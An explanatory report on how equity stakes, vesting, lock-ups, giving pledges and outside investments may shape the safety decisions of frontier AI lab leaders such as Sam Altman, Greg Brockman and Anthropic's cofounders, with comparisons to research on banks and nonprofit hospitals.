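# Frontier AI lab leaders' equity stakes, giving pledges and non-financial motives

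## What frontier lab leaders own and how pay is thought to shape safety decisions

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Their competitors include Meta and SpaceX, the rocket company that owns Elon Musk's AI business. A few people run these companies, and several think the technology could do great harm. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that set the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They also decide how much time and money their companies give up to reduce that risk.

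Pay can shape a lab leader's safety decisions, because someone who grows richer as the share price rises has a reason to favour whatever raises it. But Altman owns no shares in OpenAI, and Anthropic's seven cofounders have promised to give 80% of theirs to charity. Pay therefore either explains less here than at an ordinary company or works in a less obvious way. Other motives also need examining, such as the wish to stay in control, to leave a legacy, or to see one's own ideas about AI win.

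### Safety tradeoffs

A safety tradeoff is a decision in which a lab gives up speed, revenue or competitive position for more safety, or the reverse. Most are undramatic, such as when the people testing a newly trained model for dangerous abilities ask for another month, and a rival will release its own model in that time. A safety team may want to run experiments on chips that could otherwise train the next product or serve paying customers. Or tests may reveal a problem, and someone has to choose between holding back the release and shipping with a partial fix.

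OpenAI's record on safety is mixed. The company finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent much of the time before its release in March 2023 testing and adjusting it. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI far more capable than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

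In all these cases, the downsides of safety measures are immediate and obvious. The benefit is avoiding a harm that might have come years later, and nobody can be sure it would have happened without those measures. The argument that pay shapes safety decisions depends on this delay.

### Shares, vesting and lock-ups

Equity is ownership of a company, divided into shares. Founders and staff usually receive at least some of their shares through vesting, which means they come to own them in stages, as they stay at the company or as the company meets targets. Some pay comes as restricted stock units, each a promise of one share on vesting, and some as options, each a right to buy a share at a price fixed in advance. An option is worth something only if the share price rises above that price.

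Shares in a private company are hard to sell. They become easier to sell after an initial public offering, or listing, when the company first sells shares to the general public. Even then, insiders usually may not sell for a period after the listing, called a lock-up.

*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Most holders face a lock-up of up to 180 days. The cofounders' lock-up lasts up to 365 days, or until shortly after the results for the third quarter of 2027 if that comes sooner, but a portion of their shares is eligible for release around day 180. The cofounders could therefore sell some shares from about mid-May 2027 and the rest that autumn. They may also have sold some at the listing. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg,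 2026) notes that Anthropic's October filing named all seven as selling stockholders but left the amounts blank.

OpenAI's shareholders have no such schedule. Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, according to a September report (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*).

### The pay-horizon argument

A leader's pay horizon is how far ahead their pay encourages them to plan, and it depends on when their shares vest and when they can sell them. Some argue that a short horizon harms safety.

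1. The leader holds shares that make up a large part of what they care about.
2. They can sell those shares at a date they know in advance.
3. They therefore gain from a high price on that date. What happens to the price afterwards matters to them only for the shares they keep.
4. Spending on safety lowers the price on that date, because its cost comes before the sale and most of its benefit comes after.
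5. So the leader spends less on safety than a person who meant to hold the shares for good.

The argument depends most on step 4, which is also the step most open to doubt. If buyers could foresee the later benefit, they would pay for it on the day of the sale, and the leader would lose nothing by being careful. Suppose a safety measure lowers the company's value by *c* before the sale and raises it by *b* afterwards, and that buyers on the day recognise only a fraction *m* of that later benefit. A leader who owns a fraction *s* of the company and sells all of it gains *s*(*mb* − *c*). That leader approves the measure only if *mb* is greater than *c*, whereas a permanent holder approves it whenever *b* is greater than *c*. If buyers recognise a quarter of the benefit, a selling leader wants a measure that costs $1 billion only if it brings in more than $4 billion. The leader therefore turns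 down measures that would bring in between $1 billion and $4 billion, even though they would benefit the company.

If a leader cares only about money, the fraction *s* does not affect which way the decision goes. Such a leader would make the same choice with a 1% stake as with a 50% stake. The size of the stake starts to matter when the leader also has a motive that favors the opposite choice, because the decision then depends on how much money is weighed against that motive. Pointing out that leaders own only a little therefore does not by itself answer the argument.

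The pay horizon also explains only part of any underspending on safety. The benefit *b* covers only what the company's owners gain and mostly leaves out the harm an AI system does to everyone else, so even a permanent holder would underspend, and a longer lock-up would not fix that. A leader with a short horizon would still have reason to do some safety work, because an accident before the sale date would lower the share price. An Anthropic cofounder who cared only about money would have good reason to prevent a scandal in the summer of 2027 but very little reason to fund research that might produce results in 2032. If the argument is right, short horizons should therefore reduce long-range research more than testing just before a release.

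Evidence from ordinary companies gives the argument some support. Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen, in *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017), compared US firms by how much of the chief executive's equity was about to vest. Grants made years earlier largely fix that amount, so it is unlikely to reflect the firm's current prospects. Firms increased their research and development spending more slowly when more equity was about to vest. Safety work resembles research and development in that the cost comes early and the payoff late. The comparison is imperfect because investors in an AI lab may reward spending on research that promises a stronger model but not on research that makes the model safer.

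### What the leaders hold

Whether the argument applies to a given leader depends on that leader's holdings, which vary enormously. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, reports that Altman has no equity in OpenAI and was paid $76,001 in 2024. But Forbes put his fortune at $3.1 billion, partly from investments in other companies, including the payments firm Stripe and the fusion company Helion. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and cofounder, testified in May that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the company, and neither man has control through shares. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the value of the foundation's own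 interest at about $167 billion at the end of 2025.

Anthropic has deliberately separated voting power from financial stakes. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a US company files before a listing, describes a single special share that carries 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. A company owned by the seven cofounders holds that share. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a cofounder could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still have a say in how the special share is voted.

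Musk owns 48.4% of SpaceX and holds more than 82% of the votes, according to Chowdhury (2026), *Elon Musk’s SpaceX stake valued at nearly $907 billion after IPO*. trend.at's *Pflichtmitteilung* (2026) reports the same figures from the regulatory filing. The share counts in Meta's 2025 proxy statement, the yearly document sent to shareholders before they vote, imply that Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of the company and holds about 61% of the votes. The size of Hassabis's stake in Alphabet is not public, because the company's 2025 proxy statement covers its directors and highest-paid executives, and he is not among them.

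| Leader | Share of company | Dollar value | Voting power | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | None | None | None from shares; the OpenAI Foundation has control | February 2026, Fore; control, EconoTimes |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Not public; roughly 3.5% by estimate | Almost $30 billion | Not public; the OpenAI Foundation has control | May 2026, Bloomberg Law |
| Seven Anthropic cofounders | About 1.4% each, 10% together | $19 billion to $20 billion each at $83 a share | 50.1% of the general vote, held jointly | Shares at 30 September 2026, Lichtenberg; price at 18 November, Canelakes; votes, Anthropic |
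| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Not public | Not public | Not public; Alphabet's founders hold a majority | 2025, Alphabet's proxy statement |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | 48.4%, part of it unvested | About $907 billion | Over 82% | Shares at 30 June 2026, price in August, Chowdhury |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | About 13% | Roughly $200 billion | About 61% | Spring 2025, Meta's proxy statement |

Some of these figures are less certain than they look. The 3.5% for Brockman is calculated from his testimony and the $830 billion valuation that Fore reported three months earlier. About a quarter of Musk's 6.42 billion shares are restricted shares and options, and Musk wrote that much of his stake vests only if SpaceX does extraordinarily well. The Anthropic cofounders' counts also include some options and stock units, and their percentage fell slightly when Anthropic issued new shares at the listing.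 Their row leaves out Benjamin Mann, who has been at Anthropic since its founding and is often called a cofounder, because Anthropic did not list his stake.

The table shows that only some leaders of frontier labs own little. Altman does, and Hassabis may. Each Anthropic cofounder holds only about 1.4% of the company, but that is about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the listing price of $83.

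For a safety decision, the dollar value of a leader's stake matters more than the percentage. If a delay took 1% off a company's value, each Anthropic cofounder would lose about $200 million on paper, Musk would lose about $9 billion at SpaceX, and Altman would lose nothing at OpenAI, at least directly. It is less clear how much losing $200 million would matter to someone with $20 billion. There is little that person could buy with $20 billion but not with $19.8 billion, which suggests that a founder might give up the difference easily. But plenty of very rich people keep working to become richer, for rank or for what they could fund, so the money may still matter to them.

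Altman's lack of a stake, the Anthropic pledges and the other possible motives challenge different steps of the argument. Step 1 does not hold for Altman. If OpenAI under Altman makes much the same tradeoffs as labs whose leaders hold billions, then leaders' shares probably explain little of what any of them do. The pledges challenge step 3, since the gain from a high share price would go to charity. But a founder with plans for the donated money may still want a high price, and the pledges are not binding. Canelakes reports that Anthropic's filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

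Leaders with motives other than money weigh *s*(*mb* − *c*) + *v*, where *v* is what the decision is worth to them apart from money. A leader with no shares weighs only *v*, which may not favour caution. A leader who badly wants to be first to build a powerful system may cut testing short without earning anything from it, while one who wants to be remembered as the person who got AI right may insist on more testing. Evidence that a leader does not care about money is therefore a very poor guide to how careful that leader will be.

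### Evidence about motive

A decision to hurry or to wait usually fits several motives, so it seldom settles which one was at work. Public statements are the most plentiful evidence but the weakest, because they show what a leader wants a given audience to believe, and leaders speak to several audiences. Leaders can understate their concern for safety as well as exaggerate it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's filing closely and concluded that Anthropic was playing down, for investors, both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Statements are most useful when one can compare what the same person told different audiences, or compare an early promise with later conduct.

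Private records, such as diaries, internal messages and emails, are better in one respect, because the writer was not performing for the public. The clearest example comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which his lawyers produced Brockman's journal from 2017. One entry reads "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", as Bloomberg Law reports. The entry shows that Brockman thought about becoming a billionaire, but it is a single line from nine years ago, picked out by people who wanted to win a case against his company. Determining how much that thought influenced his decisions about safety would require a record from the time of such a decision.

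A choice that gives up money, control or speed is better evidence of sincerity than a statement, because insincere people have a reason not to make it. How much better depends on who bears the loss and whether some other reason would have led to the same choice. For example, Altman decided not to list OpenAI in 2026. Revell (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*, reports his explanation that the company should put safety and alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) first. Altman has no shares to sell, so most of the cost of waiting falls on Brockman, on outside investors and on staff, whose stock pay averaged $1.5 million each in 2025, according to Fore.

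There may also have been a commercial reason to wait. EconoTimes reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue had not grown in two months and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections, which would make it a poor time to sell shares. But these results came after Altman's announcement, so they can't show why he made it. The forecasts OpenAI had in September would be better evidence.

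It also matters whether the person can reverse the choice. An Anthropic cofounder who pledges 80% can still back out. Dario Amodei has gone further with a small part of his holding, putting about 4.6 million shares in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts to which gifts are irrevocable. Lichtenberg notes that he still votes these shares but no longer owns them. They were worth about $380 million at the listing price and made up a little under 2% of the shares listed under his name.

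## Leading without equity: the case of OpenAI's chief executive

Altman is the only frontier lab leader known to hold no direct equity in his company. If shareholdings explain how leaders make safety tradeoffs, he would be expected to make them differently from leaders who hold billions in shares. But he is an imperfect test of that idea because he has a small indirect interest in OpenAI and large investments in other companies, several of which do business with OpenAI, and the board could still grant him shares.

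### How Altman came to hold no shares

Altman, Musk, Brockman and a group of researchers founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit, so it had no shares. In March 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in which staff and investors could hold stakes, to raise the billions of dollars it expected to spend on computing power. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit, whose board stayed in charge.

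The new structure relied on disinterested directors, who have no financial stake in the company. OpenAI (2019) announced that only a minority of directors could hold stakes at any one time, and that only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Robison (2023) reports in *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI* that Altman chose not to take a stake so that most of the board would stay independent.

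The rule did not require Altman in particular to go without equity. The board had eight members in March 2019, and three of them worked at OpenAI: Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. All three could have held stakes and still been a minority, as long as none of the five outsiders held one. Having no stake did let Altman vote on decisions such as payouts to investors and employees, which directors with stakes had to sit out.

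In May 2023 Altman told a Senate hearing that he had no equity in OpenAI and that his pay covered his health insurance. "I'm doing this because I love it," he said (*Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO*, Business Today, 2026). A month later, he told a Bloomberg conference that he had "enough money" and had considered taking a single share just to stop people asking.

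The question came up again in September 2024, when OpenAI was planning to turn its subsidiary into a more conventional company. Under the plan, Altman would receive equity for the first time, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chair says board has discussed equity compensation for CEO Sam Altman*. Bloomberg reported a possible stake of 7%, worth more than $10 billion at the $150 billion valuation OpenAI was then seeking. Altman told staff there were no plans for a "giant equity stake" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake*). Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said directors had discussed whether paying Altman in equity would help the company and its mission. They had not discussed specific figures or decided anything.

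Altman's denial ruled out a giant stake and any "current plans", but not a smaller or later grant. At the $850 billion valuation reported in April 2026, 7% of OpenAI would be worth about $60 billion, ignoring any dilution since. There is no public evidence that anyone offered Altman that stake, so he should not be credited with turning it down.

OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, then held 26% of the company, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and investors held the other 47%. The deal also removed the caps on profit, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains, so shareholders could now gain without limit, but Altman still had no shares.

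By then the original reason for Altman having no equity had weakened. OpenAI counts seven of the foundation's eight directors as independent, and the eighth is Altman, the only executive. He could therefore own shares and most of the board would still be disinterested. Two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, dispute this count because three of the seven run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could gain from its growth. By their count, giving Altman a stake would leave only four of the eight directors without an interest, which is not a majority. Musk's lawsuit may also have discouraged a grant. It accused Altman of enriching himself at a charity's expense, and a grant worth billions shortly before the trial would have helped Musk's lawyers.

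Altman confirmed in an interview published in October 2026 that he still holds no direct equity, and no report of a grant had appeared by early December. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times on the foundation's new tax filing, notes that the filing covers the foundation's finances at the end of 2025, so it would not record a grant that the board made in 2026.

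### What he holds instead

Altman's indirect interest in OpenAI comes through Y Combinator, the startup investor he ran when he cofounded the lab. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that he confirmed the interest under oath in May. This appears to conflict with an earlier article, *OpenAI may soon be the most valuable private company* (Burleigh, 2025), which cites an OpenAI spokesperson who said that Altman had already sold an indirect stake of less than a fraction of a percent. He may have had two such interests and sold one. The size of his remaining interest is not public. Altman calls it a "tiny, tiny sliver", but at a valuation of $850 billion, each hundredth of a percent of OpenAI is worth $85 million.

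Most of Sam Altman's wealth is outside OpenAI. His venture funds have invested in more than 400 companies, and one estimate put the holdings he controlled in early 2024 at $2.8 billion or more. His early investments of $100,000 each in Airbnb and Uber have little to do with AI. But OpenAI has made or discussed deals with other companies that he helped start or in which he or his family has an interest.

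| Company | Altman's interest | Dealings with OpenAI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion, nuclear fusion | Shareholder since 2014; put in $375 million | Right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power by 2035; OpenAI declined to invest | Business Today; amount, Burleigh |
| Reddit, online forums | Stake worth an estimated $600 million after its 2024 listing | Licence to use Reddit's posts, May 2024 | Stake, Burleigh; licence, the companies' announcement |
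| Retro Biosciences, longevity drugs | Put in $180 million | Joint work on a model for designing proteins | Investment, Burleigh; joint work, OpenAI |
| Stoke Space, rockets | Altman's husband invested through the family office | Altman proposed that OpenAI buy it or take control; talks ended | Business Today |
| Merge Labs, brain implants and similar devices | Helped to establish it; board seat but no equity | OpenAI is backing it and will collaborate on AI | Business Today |

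Altman has also pledged startup shares to JPMorgan as security for a line of credit, which he uses to make further investments. A lender can usually ask for more security when pledged shares fall in value. Altman may therefore care what his startup shares are worth this year, even if he means to keep them for decades. That could give him a short pay horizon outside OpenAI, even though he has no OpenAI shares to sell.

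### How a deal could pay him

Reddit's shares rose by about 10% after Reddit and OpenAI announced their licensing deal in May 2024. A 10% rise in Altman's $600 million stake is worth $60 million, several hundred times his yearly salary at OpenAI. The companies disclosed that Altman was a Reddit shareholder and said that OpenAI's chief operating officer had led the talks and that its independent directors had approved the deal. Altman made money from a decision by the company he runs, but there is no sign that he made the decision or that it was bad for OpenAI.

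Helion is more troubling. Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in a $1 billion funding round for the company, according to Business Today's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. The round would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, over six times its previous valuation. At the time, Helion was running low on cash and was behind on its promises to demonstrate a breakthrough.

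Suppose for illustration that Altman owned 1% of Helion. His stake would have risen from less than $60 million at the old valuation to almost $350 million at the new one, a paper gain of nearly $300 million, and OpenAI would have supplied half the money in the round that set the new price. Now suppose that OpenAI's $500 million bought shares really worth only $100 million. OpenAI's owners would have lost $400 million. A chief executive with 7% of OpenAI would have borne $28 million of that loss, while Altman would have borne almost none of it. His lack of a stake in OpenAI makes this kind of conflict worse, because he can gain from his Helion shares when OpenAI overpays without sharing in OpenAI's loss.

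For a leader with outside investments, the calculation from the previous section therefore becomes *s*(*mb* − *c*) + *g* + *v*, where *g* is the effect of the decision on those investments. Altman's *s* is close to zero, so his decisions barely affect his money from OpenAI, and he is left weighing mostly *g* and his non-financial motives, *v*.

In a safety decision, Altman's financial interest in Helion would push *g* towards speed, because Helion's power agreement is worth more the faster OpenAI builds data centres. If OpenAI paused the training of larger models for a long time, it would need less electricity, and Helion, which has cited the agreement to prospective investors, would have less to offer them. A one-month delay to test a new model would hardly matter to a contract that runs to 2035. Altman's interest in Helion is therefore unlikely to explain OpenAI's release dates, but he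 does stand to gain more from fast growth than from slow growth.

In response to the conflict-of-interest questions, Altman testified at the trial that he had disclosed his interests fully and recused himself where appropriate. Recusal means taking no part in the formal decision, but Altman still proposed the Helion investment and asked the Japanese firm SoftBank to back Helion while SoftBank was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. Some employees felt uneasy about reviewing a deal their boss wanted, and some avoided the internal channel for discussing it because they worried that their messages might become evidence in court.

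But OpenAI turned the investment down. That is fairly good evidence that someone there could refuse Altman, at least on a proposal that staff thought technically doubtful. Helion then cut its target to $250 million at a $15 billion valuation, still well over twice its previous valuation, and Altman left Helion's board in March.

The directors who briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023 had worried about how little they knew of his investments. The board that replaced them adopted stricter conflict policies and set up an audit committee but has not published the details, so outsiders can't tell whether the rules cover informal lobbying or a spouse's investments, the central issues in the Helion and Stoke Space cases. Taylor's defense of Altman as "uniquely qualified" to lead the company does not address these concerns about conflicts of interest.

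### Why a zero stake raises suspicion

In the October interview with Vanity Fair, Altman said that taking no equity had been a mistake. He called it a "big trust-destroying thing" and explained that most people do not think about the world that way (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). He said that money used to motivate him a great deal but that he no longer wanted more things, and he wished he had taken the stock.

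Giving up money can, surprisingly, make people trust a chief executive less. People can easily understand why a chief executive with a large stake works so hard. If there is no stake, they look for another motive, and a wish to do good is only one possibility.

Learning that a leader has no shares makes money a less likely motive, but it does not help distinguish a leader who wants power from one who serves the mission if both would be equally willing to go without. Suppose an observer starts out 60% confident that a leader mainly wants money, 20% that the leader mainly wants power, and 20% that the leader mainly serves the mission. If one in ten money-seekers would run the company without shares, compared with half of each other group, the observer should lower the money explanation to about 23% and raise each of the others to about 38%, nearly double. These numbers are invented, but the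 result does not depend much on them. Altman told Vanity Fair that power "would be closer to true" than money as an account of why he does the job.

Altman's lack of equity also makes investors uneasy. Fortune (2024) quotes Andy Harrison, who runs the venture capital firm S32, as saying, "Typically, you'd be concerned if the CEO didn't have aligned interest". Altman and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, both told staff that year that investors had raised the matter. A chief executive without shares can make decisions that ruin the share price without losing money personally. People who fear that OpenAI will put profit before safety might welcome that. When Vanity Fair asked what would happen if a listed OpenAI missed its profit targets and the stock fell, Altman answered, "Then it falls." He added that OpenAI was ready to grow its revenue more slowly than it could. Brockman would have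 found that answer harder to give, because he would lose money if the stock fell.

Altman made matters worse by telling the Senate that he had no equity without mentioning the Y Combinator interest. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, used the omission at trial to attack his honesty, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports. The interest may well be too small to affect anything Altman does, but because his claim was absolute, even a small exception gave critics grounds to challenge it. Saying that he owned almost none of the company would have been safer.

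Altman's regret also warrants some skepticism, though he may be entirely sincere. He would probably need the board's approval to get shares now, and restoring public trust is a more attractive reason to give than wanting to be paid. In any case, a leader who hopes for a grant already has a financial interest in the company. If the board gave him a fixed percentage of the company, a higher valuation would make the grant worth more, but if it gave him a fixed dollar amount, a lower share price would get him more shares. Anyone judging how much OpenAI's share price matters to Altman would need to know whether he expects a grant and on what terms.

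He testified that he donated $3.75 million to the nonprofit when it started and later gave early employees equity interests of his own worth "a multiple of that". These gifts are better evidence that he wanted OpenAI to succeed than anything he told Vanity Fair, but they don't show whether he wanted it to be careful in doing so.

### Brockman's $30 billion

Brockman worked beside Altman for the same decade and has a stake that he valued in court at almost $30 billion. Forbes estimated his fortune at $25.5 billion in September, eight times Altman's, according to The Business Index's *Greg Brockman Is Now Worth Eight Times More Than Sam Altman* (2026). If a delay reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, Brockman would lose up to $300 million on paper.

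Brockman's journal suggests that he was thinking about money early. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) gives more of the passages that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted in January 2026 when she sent Musk's case to trial. In September 2017, while the founders were negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company, Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. He wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". That November he wrote, "It would be nice to be making the billions". He also worried about honesty. He and Altman had just assured Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, and he wrote that if they adopted a for-profit form three months later, "it was a lie".

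Brockman testified that his pay came second to the mission. Bloomberg Law reports that Molo asked why, in that case, he had not given most of his stake to the foundation. The question is fair, because Brockman once aimed for $1 billion and now has almost $30 billion, so he could give away about $29 billion and still have what he aimed for. But putting the mission first doesn't require giving up everything else, and his journal is consistent with his testimony. Within a few months, it shows him wanting money, wanting freedom from Musk and feeling uncomfortable about misleading him. None of the published entries concerns a choice between safety and money.

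In principle, Altman and Brockman make a good natural experiment. They lead the same company, face the same rivals and see the same test results, but Brockman owns a great deal of the company and Altman almost none of it. If shares drive safety decisions, Brockman should push for earlier releases more often than Altman does. Checking this would require meeting minutes or messages about release decisions, which OpenAI does not publish. The two men are also close allies (Brockman resigned within hours when the board dismissed Altman in 2023), so they may hide their disagreements or not have many.

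The trial did not settle whether Altman or Brockman put money before the mission. Musk asked the court to undo the for-profit conversion, remove both men from their posts and award more than $130 billion, which he wanted to go to the nonprofit. Semafor reports that on 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late under the statute of limitations. The verdict therefore did not decide whether the two men had acted properly. The trial is useful here mainly for the sworn testimony and private records it made public.

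### Do leaders without a stake act differently?

Few chief executives of large companies hold no shares, so the research used here comes from other organisations. Some chief executives, including Steve Jobs at Apple and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, have taken a salary of one dollar. Gilberto Loureiro, Anil Makhija and Dan Zhang studied 50 such executives in *The Ruse of a One-Dollar CEO Salary* (2011). On average, these executives gave up about $610,000 in salary and gained roughly $2 million in equity-based pay, which attracts less public attention, and their total pay did not fall. The paper concludes that the gesture mostly served wealthy, influential and overconfident executives and was not a real sacrifice on shareholders' behalf.

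Sophia Hamm, Michael Jung and Clare Wang were less harsh in *Making Sense of One Dollar CEO Salaries* (2015), where they treated the choice as a trade-off between costs and benefits, without presuming it was a trick. Fifty executives is also a small sample, and an executive who swaps salary for shares does take on more risk.

The most important difference between Altman and these executives is that they kept their shares and he has none. The study is still a useful warning that a chief executive's visible pay can shrink while less visible pay grows. In Altman's case, the less visible part would be his outside investments. The Helion proposal raises that concern, but the rest of his portfolio mostly doesn't, because he made many of those investments long before OpenAI had anything to offer the companies.

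Harrison's point about aligned interests raises the opposite possibility, that owning shares makes a leader more careful. Banks offer a test, because a bank's failure also hurts people who own no shares in it. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz compared nearly 100 US banks by how closely the chief executive's incentives before the 2008 crash matched those of shareholders. Banks with closer alignment did no better in the crisis, and some evidence suggested they did worse. Their chief executives also lost a great deal of their own money, which suggests they had not seen the danger. Owning shares can't make leaders avoid a risk they fail to recognise, and it gives them a reason to take risks that shareholders like.

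Hospitals are closer to OpenAI's situation. In the United States, nonprofit hospitals compete with for-profit ones for the same patients, but nobody owns shares in a nonprofit. If organisations cared less about money when nobody held a stake in them, nonprofit hospitals should respond less than for-profit ones when the government changes what it pays for.

Mark Duggan tested this in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (2000). From the early 1990s, California paid extra to hospitals where poor patients made up at least about a quarter of all patients. Hospitals could therefore earn much more by admitting additional patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Duggan compared for-profit, nonprofit and government hospitals, and found that nonprofits responded to the payments as strongly as for-profits did. Both drew profitable Medicaid patients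 away from government hospitals and left the uninsured there. The nonprofits added most of the new revenue to their financial reserves, and Duggan found no improvement in the health of the poor.

This result is evidence against expecting Altman's lack of equity to make OpenAI cautious. The directors and managers of nonprofit hospitals have no shares to sell, yet they pursued revenue as if they did. Their own pay might explain this if it rose with the hospital's profits. Karen Joynt and colleagues tested for that link in *Compensation of Chief Executive Officers at Nonprofit US Hospitals* (2014), which covered 1,877 chief executives with average pay of about $596,000 in 2009. They found no significant association between pay and a hospital's profit margins or death rates. More likely, hospitals pursue revenue because they need money to survive and grow, whoever runs them.

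OpenAI needs money for much the same reason, and in far larger amounts. Altman testified that he and Brockman raised about $50 million from charitable donors, but that the work required hundreds of millions and then billions. Molo suggested that philanthropy could have paid for it, noting that Stanford had raised $3 billion. Altman replied that he did not believe he could raise $200 billion for a nonprofit that way. Whoever runs OpenAI has to please investors and customers to pay for computing power, whether or not they own shares in the company.

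Later hospital research is more encouraging. In *Medicare Upcoding and Hospital Ownership* (2004), Elaine Silverman and Jonathan Skinner studied upcoding, the practice of recording a patient's illness as more serious than it is to collect a larger payment. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of patients with pneumonia or other respiratory infections whom hospitals placed in the highest-paying category rose by 10 percentage points at nonprofits and 23 points at for-profits. Upcoding is cheating, whereas admitting more Medicaid patients is legal and arguably what California wanted. Nonprofits may pursue money as eagerly as for-profits by respectable means but be less willing to cheat for it.

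Competition also affects how nonprofits behave. In a second paper on the California payments, *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals* (2002), Duggan found that nonprofit hospitals responded more strongly to the payments in areas with many for-profit hospitals, apparently because they copied their competitors. Nearly all of OpenAI's main rivals are for-profit companies, so this evidence suggests that OpenAI would behave more like them whether or not its chief executive owns equity.

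The largest rise in Silverman and Skinner's study, 37 percentage points, came at hospitals that converted from nonprofit to for-profit. OpenAI's subsidiary was already a for-profit before 2025, but the restructuring removed the limits on what its investors could earn. Altman held no direct equity before or after the change, so if OpenAI has since become keener on revenue, a change in his stake can't be the cause. The hospital figure is only a rough guide for OpenAI, because hospitals that convert are often already short of money, and some would probably have upcoded more even without converting.

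## What a pledge to give away equity does to a founder's incentives

Altman never took a direct stake in OpenAI, while Anthropic's seven cofounders took large stakes in their company and have promised to give most of the money away. Such a promise would make some founders care less about the share price, but a founder who badly wants to fund particular causes has a reason to want a higher price, because it would pay for more of them.

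### What the cofounders promised

Dario Amodei announced the pledge in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of AI. He worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*. Amodei wrote that rich people have an obligation to help, and he regretted that many in the technology industry had come to see philanthropy as fraudulent or useless.

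Forbes then estimated each cofounder's fortune at about $3.7 billion, which made the pledge worth roughly $21 billion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) puts it at $112 billion at the listing price of $83. The cofounders pledged a fraction of their shares, so the pledge grew over those ten months without anyone promising more. Each dollar on the share price adds about $1.35 billion to its value.

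Anthropic repeated the pledge in its October filing and called it voluntary and revocable. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, notes that the cofounders could give through charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or other vehicles. They have not decided when or to whom they will give.

The cofounders can't yet move most of their shares, because the lock-up runs until about mid-May 2027 for some of them and until that autumn for the rest. Pollard reports that many employees aren't allowed even to give away most of their shares before the spring. If the same restriction applies to the cofounders, a lack of large share gifts before May would be weak evidence that they are insincere. They could still give cash, including anything they made by selling shares at the listing. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November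 that at least one of the cofounders would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children.

News reports often mention the pledge alongside two other commitments that the cofounders do not fund alone. One is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, announced in October. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), subject to stockholder approval, the company commits 5% of its shares, and the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund may donate to nonprofits or pay groups of people directly, such as workers who lose out to AI, but may not use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic controls the shares until the fund distributes them.

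The other commitment is a donation match for employees. Anthropic gives three shares for every share a longer-serving employee pledges and one for every share a newer employee pledges. About half of the staff take part, according to Canelakes.

| Commitment | Value at $83 a share | Can the giver back out? | When money could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cofounders' pledge, 80% of personal equity | $112 billion | Yes | Some from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
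| Public Benefit Fund, 846.8 million shares | About $70 billion | Anthropic owns the fund | No timetable announced |
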